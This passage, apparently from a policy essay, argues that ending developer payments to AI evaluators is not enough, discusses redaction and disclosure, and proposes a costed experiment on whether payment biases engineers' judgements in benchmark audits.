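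Ending developers' payments to evaluators is worthwhile but insufficient. METR takes no money from developers, yet it admits that its relationships with them affected its decisions. A developer that chooses its evaluators and controls their access keeps much of the influence that a paying client would have. An evaluator can avoid this for benchmarks on public tasks by buying ordinary access to the released model, but not for unreleased models or developers' secret tests.

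An evaluator's right to publish needs separate protection. If a developer can redact the evaluator's report, the evaluator should at least be able to say so and explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, as METR and Apollo can. A benchmark audit rarely needs redactions on the scale of METR's report, because a finding that a test requires an unstated function name reveals nothing about how a developer trains its models.

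Disclosure is still worth having because it takes little effort and shows other people where to check. It is most useful when it comes with an independent score or separate results for seen and unseen tasks, and least useful when it is only a sentence at the bottom of a launch page.

Researchers could directly test how payment affects benchmark audits. Aggarwal and Hu already have 344 coding tasks whose status is known. Forty engineers could each judge 20 of them, after learning that a particular developer's model had failed every one. Half the engineers would work for that developer and half for a neutral fund, at the same rate. If the neutral group wrongly called 10% of sound tasks broken and the developer's group 17%, a trial with 400 verdicts on sound tasks from each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the engineers' errors were independent. At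 an hour per task and $150 an hour, the trial would cost about $120,000.
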